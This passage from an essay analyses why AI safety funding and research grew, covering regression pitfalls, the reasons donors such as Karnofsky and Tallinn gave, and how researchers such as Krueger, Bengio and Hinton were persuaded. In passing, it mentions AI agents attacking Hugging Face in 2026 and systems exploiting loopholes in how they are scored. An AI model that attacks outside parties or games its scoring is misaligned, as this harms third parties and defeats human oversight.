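Money's effect is four times as large in one imaginary history as in the other, yet plotting researchers against grants would give similar slopes, 0.84 and 0.96. In the history where money has the larger effect, someone who held money fixed would also conclude that capability progress hardly mattered, even though capability progress set off most of the growth in both histories.

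Epidemiologists call this the "Table 2 fallacy", because their papers tend to print regression results in the second table, where readers take every figure as the same kind of effect. It is common in other fields too. Hünermund and Louw (2020), in *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis*, reviewed two leading management journals and found that researchers interpreted their control variables this way in over 47 percent of the papers with suitable regressions. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* gives the familiar example of a single regression of health on education, occupation and income. Education leads to better jobs and higher pay, so its figure leaves out any effect it has on health through them. Money and capability progress likewise need separate regressions. The one for money's effect should control for capability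 progress, and the one for capability progress's effect should not control for money.

### Why yearly figures cannot settle the matter

The example is easier to analyse than the real history because it has a known diagram, exact measurements and effects that never change. The real series are short, with at most thirteen years of spending estimates and eight of conference counts. Three-quarters of the safety papers in those counts date from 2025 and 2026, so those two years would largely determine any line fitted to the totals.

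Nearly everything relevant also rose over the period. Any two quantities that grow at steady rates correlate perfectly on a logarithmic scale, because both form straight lines that slope upwards. Sales of electric cars might track the number of safety papers about as well as grants do. Analysts often deal with this by comparing changes from one year to the next. A regression would then have to estimate a baseline and the effects of money and capability progress from only seven changes in the paper counts.

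The shared trend also causes a deeper problem. To separate two causes, an analyst needs cases in which one was high and the other low, a requirement Bulbulia calls positivity. Nobody has observed the AI of 2026 alongside 2014's level of grant funding, or the reverse. A regression will still produce an estimate for such a case by extrapolating beyond the data.

Nobody knows the delays either. A grant that pays a salary may add a researcher within months, but one that supports a doctoral student may take five years to show up in papers. An analyst who allows delays of zero to four years for both money and capability progress has 25 combinations to try on a handful of data points. Some will probably favour money and others capability progress. *b* is also unlikely to have stayed the same, since a million dollars could have kept a small institute open in 2010 but might pay for only a few months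 of computing in 2026.

Imperfect measures can even reverse the ranking. A benchmark score, for example, is only a stand-in for capability progress as people saw it. Suppose that in the original example, where money's effect is 0.2, the analyst's measure of capability progress contains random error with a variance of 0.25. The measure is still good, with a correlation of about 0.9 with capability progress as people saw it. The regression now gives about 0.56 for money and 0.36 for capability progress. Money appears to be the stronger influence because its coefficient includes some of the effect of capability progress that the faulty measure misses.

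Ideas are even harder to measure, because counting books or forum posts would not show how persuasive they were or who read them. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that an analyst cannot block a path by holding fixed something that nobody has observed, so the path from money back through ideas to researchers stays open. The figure for capability progress may also be wrong because ideas are unmeasured. Hünermund and Louw simulated 1,000 cases in which a control variable had no direct effect on the outcome but shared a cause with an unmeasured variable that did. The regression put the control's effect at 0.54, but this fell to about zero when they added the missing variable.

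Hünermund and Louw also suggest dealing with unmeasured causes by looking at why some cases received a treatment. Researchers often know a good deal about that, even when they could never list everything that affects the outcome. Greenland and Pearl show that holding fixed whatever acts directly on a cause always closes its back-door paths. The table lists donor conviction, donor wealth and the number of researchers in earlier years as acting directly on money in a given year, and earlier grants matter as well. Suppose two donors were equally convinced and equally rich, had given the same sums before and faced the same supply of researchers. If one now gave less because of a lawsuit or a slow board, the difference would be close to random. Conviction is hard to measure, but a few donors gave most of the money, and several of them wrote down their reasons.

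## Finding out what convinced the donors

There are so few large donors that a historian can study whether capability progress convinced each one. The historian first collects everything a donor said about AI risk, with dates, and then sorts the reasons the donor gave. These might be an argument, the opinion of experts, a new result in AI or a gap that no other funder was filling. Each explanation predicts that some things will be in this record and others will not, so the historian finally checks the record against those predictions.

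Dates matter because a cause cannot come after its effect. They also help show which of the donors' explanations to believe. If a donor says in 2012 what would change her mind, and then changes it when that happens, her explanation is more credible than one given years after the change.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists call this process tracing. Stephen Van Evera of MIT named two of its standard tests. A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if a hypothesis is true. For example, if a particular AI system convinced a donor, she must have heard of it before she was convinced. Failing the test nearly rules the hypothesis out, but passing proves little, since she had probably heard of many other things too.

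A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the hypothesis were false. Suppose the donor had written to her lawyer a week after a model's release, saying she was doubling a bequest because of what she had seen the model do. The letter would nearly prove that the model's capabilities had persuaded her to give more. Few people write such letters, though, so not finding one would count only slightly against the hypothesis.

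Bayes's rule quantifies the difference by multiplying the odds on a hypothesis by how many times as likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. In this invented example, the hypothesis starts at 50% probability.

| | Chance of the evidence if true | Chance if false | Probability if found | Probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking-gun test | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

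Both tests need a hypothesis precise enough for evidence to disprove. Almost any evidence would be consistent with "capability progress influenced Open Philanthropy". Evidence might disprove two more precise claims: that without deep learning, Holden Karnofsky would not have taken AI risk seriously by early 2015, and that without deep learning, he would not have made it a major priority in 2016. These two claims need separate tests, because he could have believed in the risk for years without spending much on it.

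### Karnofsky from 2007 to 2016

Karnofsky left the fullest record of any large funder. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator that later gave rise to Open Philanthropy, and that same year people he met told him about Yudkowsky's institute. According to Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his long account written in 2016, he accepted from the start that very powerful AI was possible and might not share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, and hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them. He inferred that the experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to state them.

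Karnofsky's writing at the time fits this account. On the GiveWell blog in 2010, he saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI but did not think the institute was a good place for a donor's money. In notes from a February 2011 interview with its staff, he accepted many of their most controversial views, but was troubled that people who should have been better able to judge their arguments mostly ignored or disagreed with them (Karnofsky, 2011).

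In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. One of his main objections was that it overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user, whereas an agent would carry out the plan itself. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, which he thought much safer, and he worried that the institute was encouraging people to build agents. He again complained that the institute lacked impressive endorsements, and wrote that he might change his views if it obtained some or had more impressive achievements.

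In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and got to know more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues had no particular rebuttal to the institute's arguments. Most were uninterested, and some feared looking unserious. In June 2014 he added a note to *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014), written by his colleague Alexander Berger. In the note, Karnofsky guessed that the lack of work on AI risk did not come from justified confidence that nothing needed doing, and he hoped to make the cause a priority.

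*Superintelligence* came out the next month. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and found its message very similar to what the institute had been saying for years, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised the book, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem in aligning AI with human values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of the AI researchers he read made his argument about tools and agents. In 2016 he called the book's publication and reception his "most dramatic update".

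Open Philanthropy had paused its own inquiry to wait for the January 2015 Puerto Rico conference, and it sent two people there. Their reports convinced Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

He also listed some less important influences. He had learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Reinforcement learning seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning produced systems whose reasoning people could not easily inspect. Both points weakened his 2012 objection. He had also come to think better of the effective altruism community and of how the institute was run.

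### What the record supports

If the arguments had been enough on their own, Karnofsky should have acted on them soon after he understood them. By 2012 he had read most of Yudkowsky's main series of essays, and he still said no. His view then changed greatly in two years, although by his own account the arguments had changed little. The ideas still mattered because they had persuaded him by 2010 that the stakes were high, and without them the experts would have had nothing to endorse.

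There is much better evidence that expert opinion convinced the donors. Karnofsky said in advance that endorsements might change his mind, and he changed it after some arrived. This comes close to proving that endorsements persuaded him, but he had asked for endorsements of the institute, and Russell endorsed the importance of the problem. In a progress report from early 2015, Open Philanthropy also called the Puerto Rico conference a major update and pointed to the open letter and Musk's $10 million. The passage did not mention any recent AI system.

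The book's reception cannot have started the change, though, because Karnofsky was already leaning towards the cause in June 2014. That month, Berger named Russell among the people who wanted work to begin and said that the topic was attracting "some highly credentialed people". The book probably sped up a change that Karnofsky's conversations in San Francisco had begun.

Deep learning may still have mattered indirectly, by making AI researchers more receptive to the arguments. They had shown little interest in similar arguments for years. Karnofsky saw that they were more receptive in 2014 but could only guess why. One possible reason is that Bostrom wrote more clearly than his predecessors and held a post at Oxford. Another is that the researchers had just watched deep learning transform their field. Karnofsky heard from friends that many points in Bostrom's book were new to their colleagues,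 which suggests that some of the earlier lack of interest came from not knowing the arguments. A well-publicised book could have changed that in any decade, but researchers may have been more willing to read one once their own systems had started to surprise them.

His case also adds an arrow to the causal diagram, from researchers being persuaded to donors being convinced. If other funders also waited for experts, the correlation between money and researchers is partly due to persuaded researchers bringing in money. Capability progress could then have influenced donors who weren't following it, through the people they listened to.

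Deep learning more directly influenced how much priority Karnofsky gave the cause. During 2015 he came to think that powerful AI might arrive sooner than he had expected. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years. He drew on detailed discussions of recent progress with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. In one of his examples, the best programs' error rate on a standard image-recognition test fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%.

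A hoop test can rule out the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol as the reason Karnofsky shortened his forecast in 2015, because the match took place in March 2016. He mentioned the match in his post but thought it debatable whether the result should have surprised anyone.

In the same post, Karnofsky gives his own counterfactual, which historians rarely get from a decision-maker. Without his view that transformative AI might come within 20 years, he wrote, AI risk would "probably still be a focus area" but would not have had such high priority. Expecting powerful AI sooner also made the work seem more feasible. In a companion post, he explained that he had once expected AI methods to change so much that any technical safety research done at the time would probably be irrelevant. This worried him less if powerful AI might arrive within 20 years, and he had also since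 learned of specific problems that researchers could start on.

Karnofsky would therefore probably have taken the risk seriously by early 2015 even if he had never looked closely at deep learning himself, provided the experts had reacted as they did. However, he probably would not have made it a major priority in 2016. A reader of only one of his posts could easily miss half of this. The May post is mostly about progress in AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published that September, Karnofsky (2016) cites the book's reception and the conference but does not name deep learning, which falls under "other fronts". The posts do not conflict, since the first explains how soon AI might transform the world and the second explains why he stopped dismissing the danger.

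In the long account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky also said that in early 2015 he worried that the developments which convinced him "had convinced others as well", which is the confounder from a donor's point of view.

But his worry was also a reason to give less. Open Philanthropy looked for neglected causes, and a cause that many others had just discovered might no longer need its money. News that persuades other people can reduce such a funder's grants while the number of researchers grows, so a chart of grants and researchers could make money look less effective than it was. Open Philanthropy still added its money to the Future of Life Institute's programme in 2015.

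### Other donors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was convinced before deep learning took off. Staff at Yudkowsky's institute told Karnofsky in February 2011 that Tallinn had spent several days asking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their ideas. He found none and became a donor. That May, Tallinn explained his reasons to Karnofsky by telephone (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more. He argued that human intelligence had disrupted the whole planet within 100,000 years, so systems far cleverer than people would probably change it just as completely.

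Amodei, who was also on the call, suggested that a company like Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's understanding of intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except perhaps at Google. The breakthrough in image recognition came the following year, so the claim that deep learning first convinced Tallinn fails a hoop test.

Tallinn and Karnofsky had much the same evidence in 2011. Experts had neither refuted nor endorsed the institute's arguments. Tallinn gave because he could find no rebuttal, while Karnofsky held back because he couldn't find any experts who endorsed the arguments. So an argument's effect on a donor depended partly on how much that donor deferred to experts, and neither the argument nor the state of AI determined that deference.

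A gift does not prove that the giver was convinced. According to the institute's staff, Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it raised in about a year. But in 2012 Karnofsky doubted that Thiel shared the institute's fears, since Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general. Thiel may have been paying for the institute's annual conference, or for ambitious thinking about technology.

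The dates are less useful in Elon Musk's case. He recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, about a month after it came out, and gave his $10 million the following January. By then he could have read the arguments, heard from worried experts and seen what deep learning could do, so all three explanations pass the hoop test. His stated reason, that leading researchers were calling safety important, resembles Karnofsky's. By May 2016, Karnofsky reported, Musk was concentrating his time and effort, along with significant funding, on OpenAI. A historian using Musk's AI spending to measure his concern about safety would have to decide whether to count money for an organization building powerful AI.

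Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supplied Open Philanthropy's money but left a much thinner record of their reasons in those years. Tuna commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique, so she knew the case against the institute early on. The foundation deliberately gave great weight to the judgement of its leading staff, and Karnofsky said his own change of mind was a major factor in its decision to work on AI risk. To explain the couple's funding, a historian needs to know both what convinced Karnofsky and why Moskovitz and Tuna trusted him. Their trust had grown out of work on other charities and had little to do with AI.

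Sam Bankman-Fried's fund began making AI safety grants in 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted them. GPT-3, released two years earlier, could have. But Bankman-Fried had encountered effective altruism as a student around 2012 and founded FTX only in 2019, so the grants may have started when they did because he then had the money. In September 2022 the fund announced a prize for work that changed its basic assumptions about AI. The entries might have shown what evidence could persuade the fund, but FTX collapsed two months later.

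| Donor | Early dated sign of conviction | Main reason on record | Was deep learning already succeeding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | By February 2011 | No good rebuttal to the arguments | No |
| Karnofsky | June 2014 | Experts seemed to have no strong counterarguments | Yes |
| Musk | August 2014 | Leading researchers called safety important | Yes |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Grants from 2015 | Largely their staff's judgement | Yes |
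| Bankman-Fried | Grants in 2022 | Effective altruist concern for the long-term future | Yes |

The last column shows that we can learn little from the dates about what convinced most donors. Only Tallinn made up his mind before deep learning's success, so at least one donor did not need it to be convinced. We can't tell from his case how many others would have followed him if AI had stalled.

Most of the money came after donors were first convinced, and the reasons for later increases may be different. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's total giving on AI risk at about $7.5 million in September 2016. By March 2019 it had passed $110 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, and half of that was a single $55 million grant for a new policy centre at Georgetown University. Much of this fifteenfold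 increase may reflect how long it took to find places to put the money, rather than growing alarm. Karnofsky had warned in 2016 that the first year's commitment was mainly of senior staff time and that he was unsure of finding large grants to make.

GPT-3 came out after 2019, so it cannot explain that increase, though it and its successors could explain some of the growth since. To show that they did, a historian would look for evidence that the foundation raised its budget soon after a new system came out and gave that system as a reason. Internal budget papers would be better evidence than public posts, which foundations often write after they have decided.

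### When AI makes the donors rich

The route from capability progress to money through donor wealth comes down to arithmetic. A donor's annual gifts to AI safety equal three quantities multiplied together:

gifts to AI safety = wealth × share of wealth given that year × share of gifts going to AI safety

Alarm about AI can raise either share. When an AI company's value rises, its owners become wealthier, and their gifts grow in proportion even if both shares stay the same.

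The fortunes at Anthropic and OpenAI could greatly increase giving through this route. If their charitable assets paid out $37 billion a year, a tenth of their projected value, and 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion. That is slightly more than the main funders together expected to give in 2026. A chart would show donations doubling, which a reader might mistake for growing alarm about AI.

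Some of the new donors were convinced that AI safety mattered long before they became wealthy. Amodei and Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped Karnofsky estimate in 2016 how soon transformative AI might arrive. Progress in AI made their shares valuable, but they did not need convincing in 2026 because they had been discussing the dangers for a decade. Older donors invested in Anthropic too. Tallinn led its first large funding round, announced in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. FTX invested about $500 million the following year. AI progress can therefore affect the wealth even of donors who made their first fortunes elsewhere.

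A historian can separate the effects of wealth and alarm by looking at what else the donors support. If donors are giving more only because they are richer, their gifts to malaria charities should grow as fast as their gifts to AI safety. If they are giving more because AI alarms them, AI safety should take a growing share of their giving, and donors who own no AI stocks should shift their giving too. A crash in AI stocks while the systems keep improving would be another test, because it would reduce what donors can give but leave their reasons for alarm in place.

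The timing of donations can be misleading. Founders can usually sell shares much more easily once their company goes public, so their donations may jump that year regardless of progress in AI. A pledge also becomes a grant only when someone chooses a recipient. And a donor who shares Karnofsky's preference for neglected causes might see billions heading to AI safety and give to something else.

### How far to trust a donor's memory

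People are often wrong about why they did something. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and nobody mentioned position. A donor who credits a book may likewise have missed the effect of several years of exciting news about AI. Karnofsky did notice that general excitement about deep learning had risen while he was reconsidering, but he could hardly have measured its effect on him.

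He also had reasons to prefer some explanations to others, because in 2016 he was defending an unusual use of a large fortune. Being convinced by experts' failure to rebut the argument sounds more respectable than being swayed by worried friends. To his credit, he raised the possibility of his friends' influence himself. He shared a house with a former member of Bostrom's institute and called his three technical advisers close friends, but he judged that his changing social circle had played only a minor part. Outsiders have no good way to check that judgement, so it is probably the weakest part of his account.

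Other parts of Karnofsky's 2016 account are easier to check, because Open Philanthropy published notes of many of its early conversations. His emphasis on experts appears in documents from 2011, 2012, 2014 and 2015, before he could have known what he would say in 2016. Small details are less certain. He recalled attending the institute's Singularity Summit in 2011, but in 2010 he wrote that he would attend that year's. He may have gone to both.

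Even documents from the time were edited. Karnofsky and Tallinn both revised the record of their 2011 call, and in the emails they published with it, Karnofsky asks about a missing remark. According to Karnofsky's notes, Tallinn had stressed the importance of preventing any sudden leap in AI that would leave people no time to react. Tallinn answered that he had replaced the remark with something he thought more precise. The change was harmless, but most published interviews don't show what their subjects took out.

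The largest gap in the evidence probably concerns the people who never gave. Many rich people must have seen the same arguments and progress without funding anything, and they had no reason to publish an explanation. Studying only donors makes whatever they mention look more persuasive than it was. Berger's example partly fills this gap, because he recorded his doubts in the same post to which Karnofsky added his hopeful note. In June 2014 he was inclined to defer to the majority of experts, and he guessed that AI would get less money than the foundation's other leading candidates. He later became its chief executive. A dated account of how he changed his mind would give a useful second case, since he and Karnofsky worked in the same office and had much the same information.

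## Finding out what convinced the researchers

Historians can name nearly all of AI safety's large donors, but of the thousands of people who have written a safety paper, only a few have written about what persuaded them to join the field. Surveys cover more people but reveal less about each. It helps to separate what persuaded researchers from what enabled them to do the work, such as a salary, a supervisor or computers. The two can come years apart, in either order.

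### Before deep learning worked

People who joined before 2012 had not seen deep learning succeed, so it cannot have persuaded them. Yudkowsky's writing seems to have persuaded many of them. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent researchers credit his work with shaping their decision to join, though some must have read it after 2012. They mention his essays on AI risk and his long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, whose hero applies scientific reasoning to magic. The story is hardly about AI, but it led readers to LessWrong, where they found the arguments for AI risk.

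David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, entered the field just after this, and his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, suggests what had held other people back. He recalls that in 2007 a fan of the futurist Ray Kurzweil convinced him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history. He later came across arguments online that AI might take over and thought they were pretty good, but he expected AI of that kind to be at least a century away. Machine learning seemed to him like glorified statistics, and in 2009 a professor ended a five-minute talk on deep learning with the conventional wisdom that it didn't work.

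In late 2012 Krueger was giving up on a career in music and considering graduate study in any of seven subjects. He had signed up for about a dozen online courses and happened to settle on Geoffrey Hinton's course on neural networks. He learned that Hinton's team had just won the leading image-recognition contest, and he watched a network write text one character at a time, inventing plausible new words. His forecast fell from a century to a couple of decades. By the end of the afternoon he knew he had to join a deep learning group, and in 2013 he started a master's degree at Montreal.

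The arguments had existed for years without bringing Krueger into AI, so capability progress explains when he joined. But Hinton's other students generally did not come away worried about extinction. Krueger did because he already thought that people might build machines that would replace them. He believes he was only the second person to enter AI research largely because of that worry. If he is right, a dozen years of argument had brought almost nobody into mainstream AI research.

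### Academics who already worked on AI

Stuart Russell had raised the question much earlier. Chace notes in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk* that the last chapter of Russell's 1994 textbook was called "What if we succeed?" In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop that left him thinking most of the field had no interest in the long-term effects of major advances. Yet TIME's *Stuart Russell* suggests that he became preoccupied with the question only around 2013.

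GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records Russell's reasoning from about that time, so historians need not rely on his memory. He thought the case for putting off the problem was weaker than it had been five or ten years before, because progress had accelerated in many parts of AI and companies could now earn billions from small improvements. He mentioned no new argument for the danger. The interview took place about four months before *Superintelligence* came out, so the finished book cannot have persuaded him. He did already know some of Bostrom's work, and he suggested that GiveWell talk to Bostrom.

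According to *AI and Uncertainty*, Russell was listening to choral music on the Paris Metro in 2014 when he had an idea about how people should design AI. This story helps to explain what he worked on, but not why he thought the risk was real.

In the same interview, Russell explained why his colleagues paid so little attention. They associated the subject with science fiction and with people without technical credentials. They tended to hear talk of risk as an attack on their field, and they had more immediate research to do. They also had no technical framework to work in, which Russell considered the main obstacle.

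Krueger arrived in Montreal expecting AI researchers to have good reasons not to worry, to look forward to AI replacing humanity, or not to have thought about it much. Mostly they hadn't thought about it. When he told his labmates over drinks that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy.

*Superintelligence* started a real discussion, but mostly by annoying people. Krueger thinks AI researchers engaged with the subject only because the press coverage forced them to defend themselves. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, played down the danger on Radio Canada, then sent the group's mailing list the broadcast and an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Krueger objected, and the thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them his and 11 Bengio's. A survey of whether the book had convinced those researchers would have found almost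 no effect, and would have missed that they were now arguing about a subject they had previously ignored.

The next step was to give academics research problems to work on. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described practical difficulties such as harmful side effects and systems that exploit loopholes in how people score them. A machine learning researcher could work on one of these without believing anything about superintelligence. The paper belongs under ideas, but it differed from earlier work, which had mainly given reasons for alarm.

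Donors did more to enable this group than to persuade it. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. He was already convinced and had a professor's salary, so the grant cannot explain his interest, though it can explain why he soon had students and postdoctoral researchers around him. The centre may then have persuaded some of them.

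### The senior converts of 2023

Bengio's change of mind is unusually informative because he knew the arguments for years before he acted on them. In early 2015 he rejected them in arguments with his own student, who remembers him attributing the concern to people reading too much science fiction. A few years later he read a draft of Russell's 2019 book about keeping AI under human control. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio wrote that he had understood the book intellectually but had kept feeling good about his work. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening.

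When he first tried ChatGPT, he looked for its failures and found some. But within a month or two he was increasingly impressed, and GPT-4 seemed visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to give neural networks. He was struck that OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data. He cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, signed the pause letter and only then began to read more about AI safety. That reading convinced him that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

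Hinton's case is similar. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further. He had accepted much of the worry long before. Raffi Khatchadourian, writing a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, asked him whether people could control an AI, and Hinton replied that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he did not expect such an AI before 2070, and he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

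By 2023 Hinton also had a new argument, that identical programs running on different computers can share what each has learned almost instantly, whereas people talking exchange about 39 bits a second. Bengio cites this argument from a talk Hinton gave that May, and concludes that machines built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass people.

Capability progress seems to have persuaded both men, since the main arguments hardly changed between 2015 and 2023 and neither man needed a grant. But progress alone was not enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and publicly rejected their warnings. Bengio might have worried only about jobs and disinformation after ChatGPT if he had not spent years hearing about loss of control from Russell and Krueger, whom he thanks at the end of his essay.

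### After ChatGPT

Less famous people describe the same gap between knowing an argument and acting on it. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a long-time LessWrong reader recalls finding Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster intellectually convincing but doing little about it. The danger felt real to them only after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The writer Alexey Guzey acted sooner. In *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024*, he dates his full commitment to alignment to January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when he decided he had to join OpenAI.

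| Person | Had met the idea by | When it moved them | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | 1994 | Around 2013 | Faster progress and stronger commercial incentives |
| Krueger | 2007 to 2012 | Late 2012 | Deep learning worked |
| Hinton | 2015 | 2023 | Expected powerful AI much sooner |
| Bengio | 2015 | 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Forum writer | 2022 | 2026 | Agents attacked a real company |

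In every row, the idea came first and capability progress determined the timing. The pattern is suggestive, but the table leaves out people who were persuaded by the arguments immediately, because they had no delay to write about.

Applications are a better guide to how many people want to work in the field. Transformer found that MATS, a training programme that matches newcomers with mentors, received roughly twenty times as many applications as it had three years earlier, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Over about the same period, the number of people working in the field less than tripled. The timing of the surge fits ChatGPT's release, but it also fits the growing reputation of MATS, which donors fund.

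### When companies need the work done

Some people now do alignment research because companies need models that follow instructions, whether or not those companies worry about human extinction. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to continue text, and it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model it had trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

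Krueger thinks this practical value, not curiosity or fear, brought most AI researchers to alignment after 2020. He recalls that for a while students wanted to work on it, but their professors told them it was a waste of time. Within a few years nearly everyone accepted that there was an alignment problem, though many added that it did not threaten humanity's existence.

In this route, capability progress leads companies to hire researchers, which requires neither donors nor a belief in catastrophe. Pay probably strengthens the effect. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and many researchers also believe they need a company job to work on the best models. Still, ideas played some part, because Paul Christiano and other researchers concerned about advanced AI helped develop training from human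 feedback years before it had a market.

An interviewer could ask these researchers whether they would keep doing the same work if they became certain that AI would never cause a catastrophe. Those who say yes may be producing useful safety papers, but they neither joined the field nor stay in it because of the arguments about catastrophe.

### What company staff cited in July 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported the number of signatures the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

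*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list from when it had 1,134 signatures, with public comments from 70 people. Many say they had not expected the pace of progress. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years on AI evaluations at Google, called it a shock. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs the experiments. Many others complain that competition prevents any one company from slowing down. Only one mentions the attack on Hugging Face, which had become public less than two weeks before.

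None of the 70 commenters mentions Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Russell, and none credits a grant. That doesn't show that capability progress persuaded them all. Two of the signers warn of an "intelligence explosion", a phrase from Good's 1965 paper, and people seldom cite the origin of ideas that everyone around them shares. The letter is about the automation of AI research, so signers had reason to comment on speed. They were also explaining why they signed, which may have little to do with why they entered the field. Amodei and Olah, who also signed, had advised Karnofsky on the same risks a decade earlier.

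The signing rates suggest that seeing progress up close was not the only influence. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees and 3.3% of OpenAI's had signed, although both groups work with some of the most advanced systems in the world. Anthropic may attract people who were already worried, and its staff could see that their chief executive had signed. Some signers also hoped to show others how widely their colleagues shared the concern. An open letter can therefore reveal many long-held beliefs at once, and a historian who assumes that people were convinced when they signed may be wrong by years.

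### Did concern rise with progress?

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading machine learning conferences several times, asking many of the same questions each time. Most of these authors do not work on safety, so their answers can show whether progress worried AI researchers in general.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
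| Year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who wanted society to give safety research higher priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

The 2022 survey closed a few months before ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey took place almost a year after. In between, the forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years closer, to 2047. That figure is based on 1,714 answers, because not everyone was asked the question (McLean, 2024, *Big Picture AI Safety*). The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, however, and support for more safety research hardly changed. That support had already risen by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, while the forecast barely changed.

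These results fit poorly with the simple idea that better systems make researchers expect powerful AI sooner and therefore worry more, but they don't refute it. The surveys reached different people each time, so the rise before 2022 could reflect newcomers with different views. Respondents who wanted safety research to have *higher* priority were comparing it with its current level, which was rising, so support may have grown even though the share stayed at 70%. The median is also weak evidence about the people who matter most here, because AI safety employs a small fraction of AI researchers and could double in size without the typical conference author changing their mind.

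In another study, Vael Gates tried to persuade researchers directly. In early 2022, before ChatGPT, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, mostly conference authors not chosen for any interest in safety, and presented the main arguments about risk. Five or six months later, 51% of those who replied to a follow-up said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. So arguments could change minds without a startling new system, though far fewer people changed what they did. The figures may somewhat overstate the arguments' effect, since people who agree to a long interview about AI's future are probably more open-minded than those who ignore the invitation.

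### How people found their way in, and who paid

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the AI safety community sustains itself and spreads its ideas. They looked at web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. These can all recruit people too, and they all have costs.

| Channel | What it offers a newcomer | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
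| Web forums | Arguments, and people to discuss them with | Donors pay for staff and software, but most contributors write for nothing |
| Career advice | Guides, calls with an adviser, job listings | Donors |
| Forecasting | Estimates of when powerful AI will arrive | Donors pay for reports and tournaments, while many forecasters volunteer |
| Research papers | Problems to work on | Universities, companies and donors |
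| Prize competitions | Cash and recognition | Donors |

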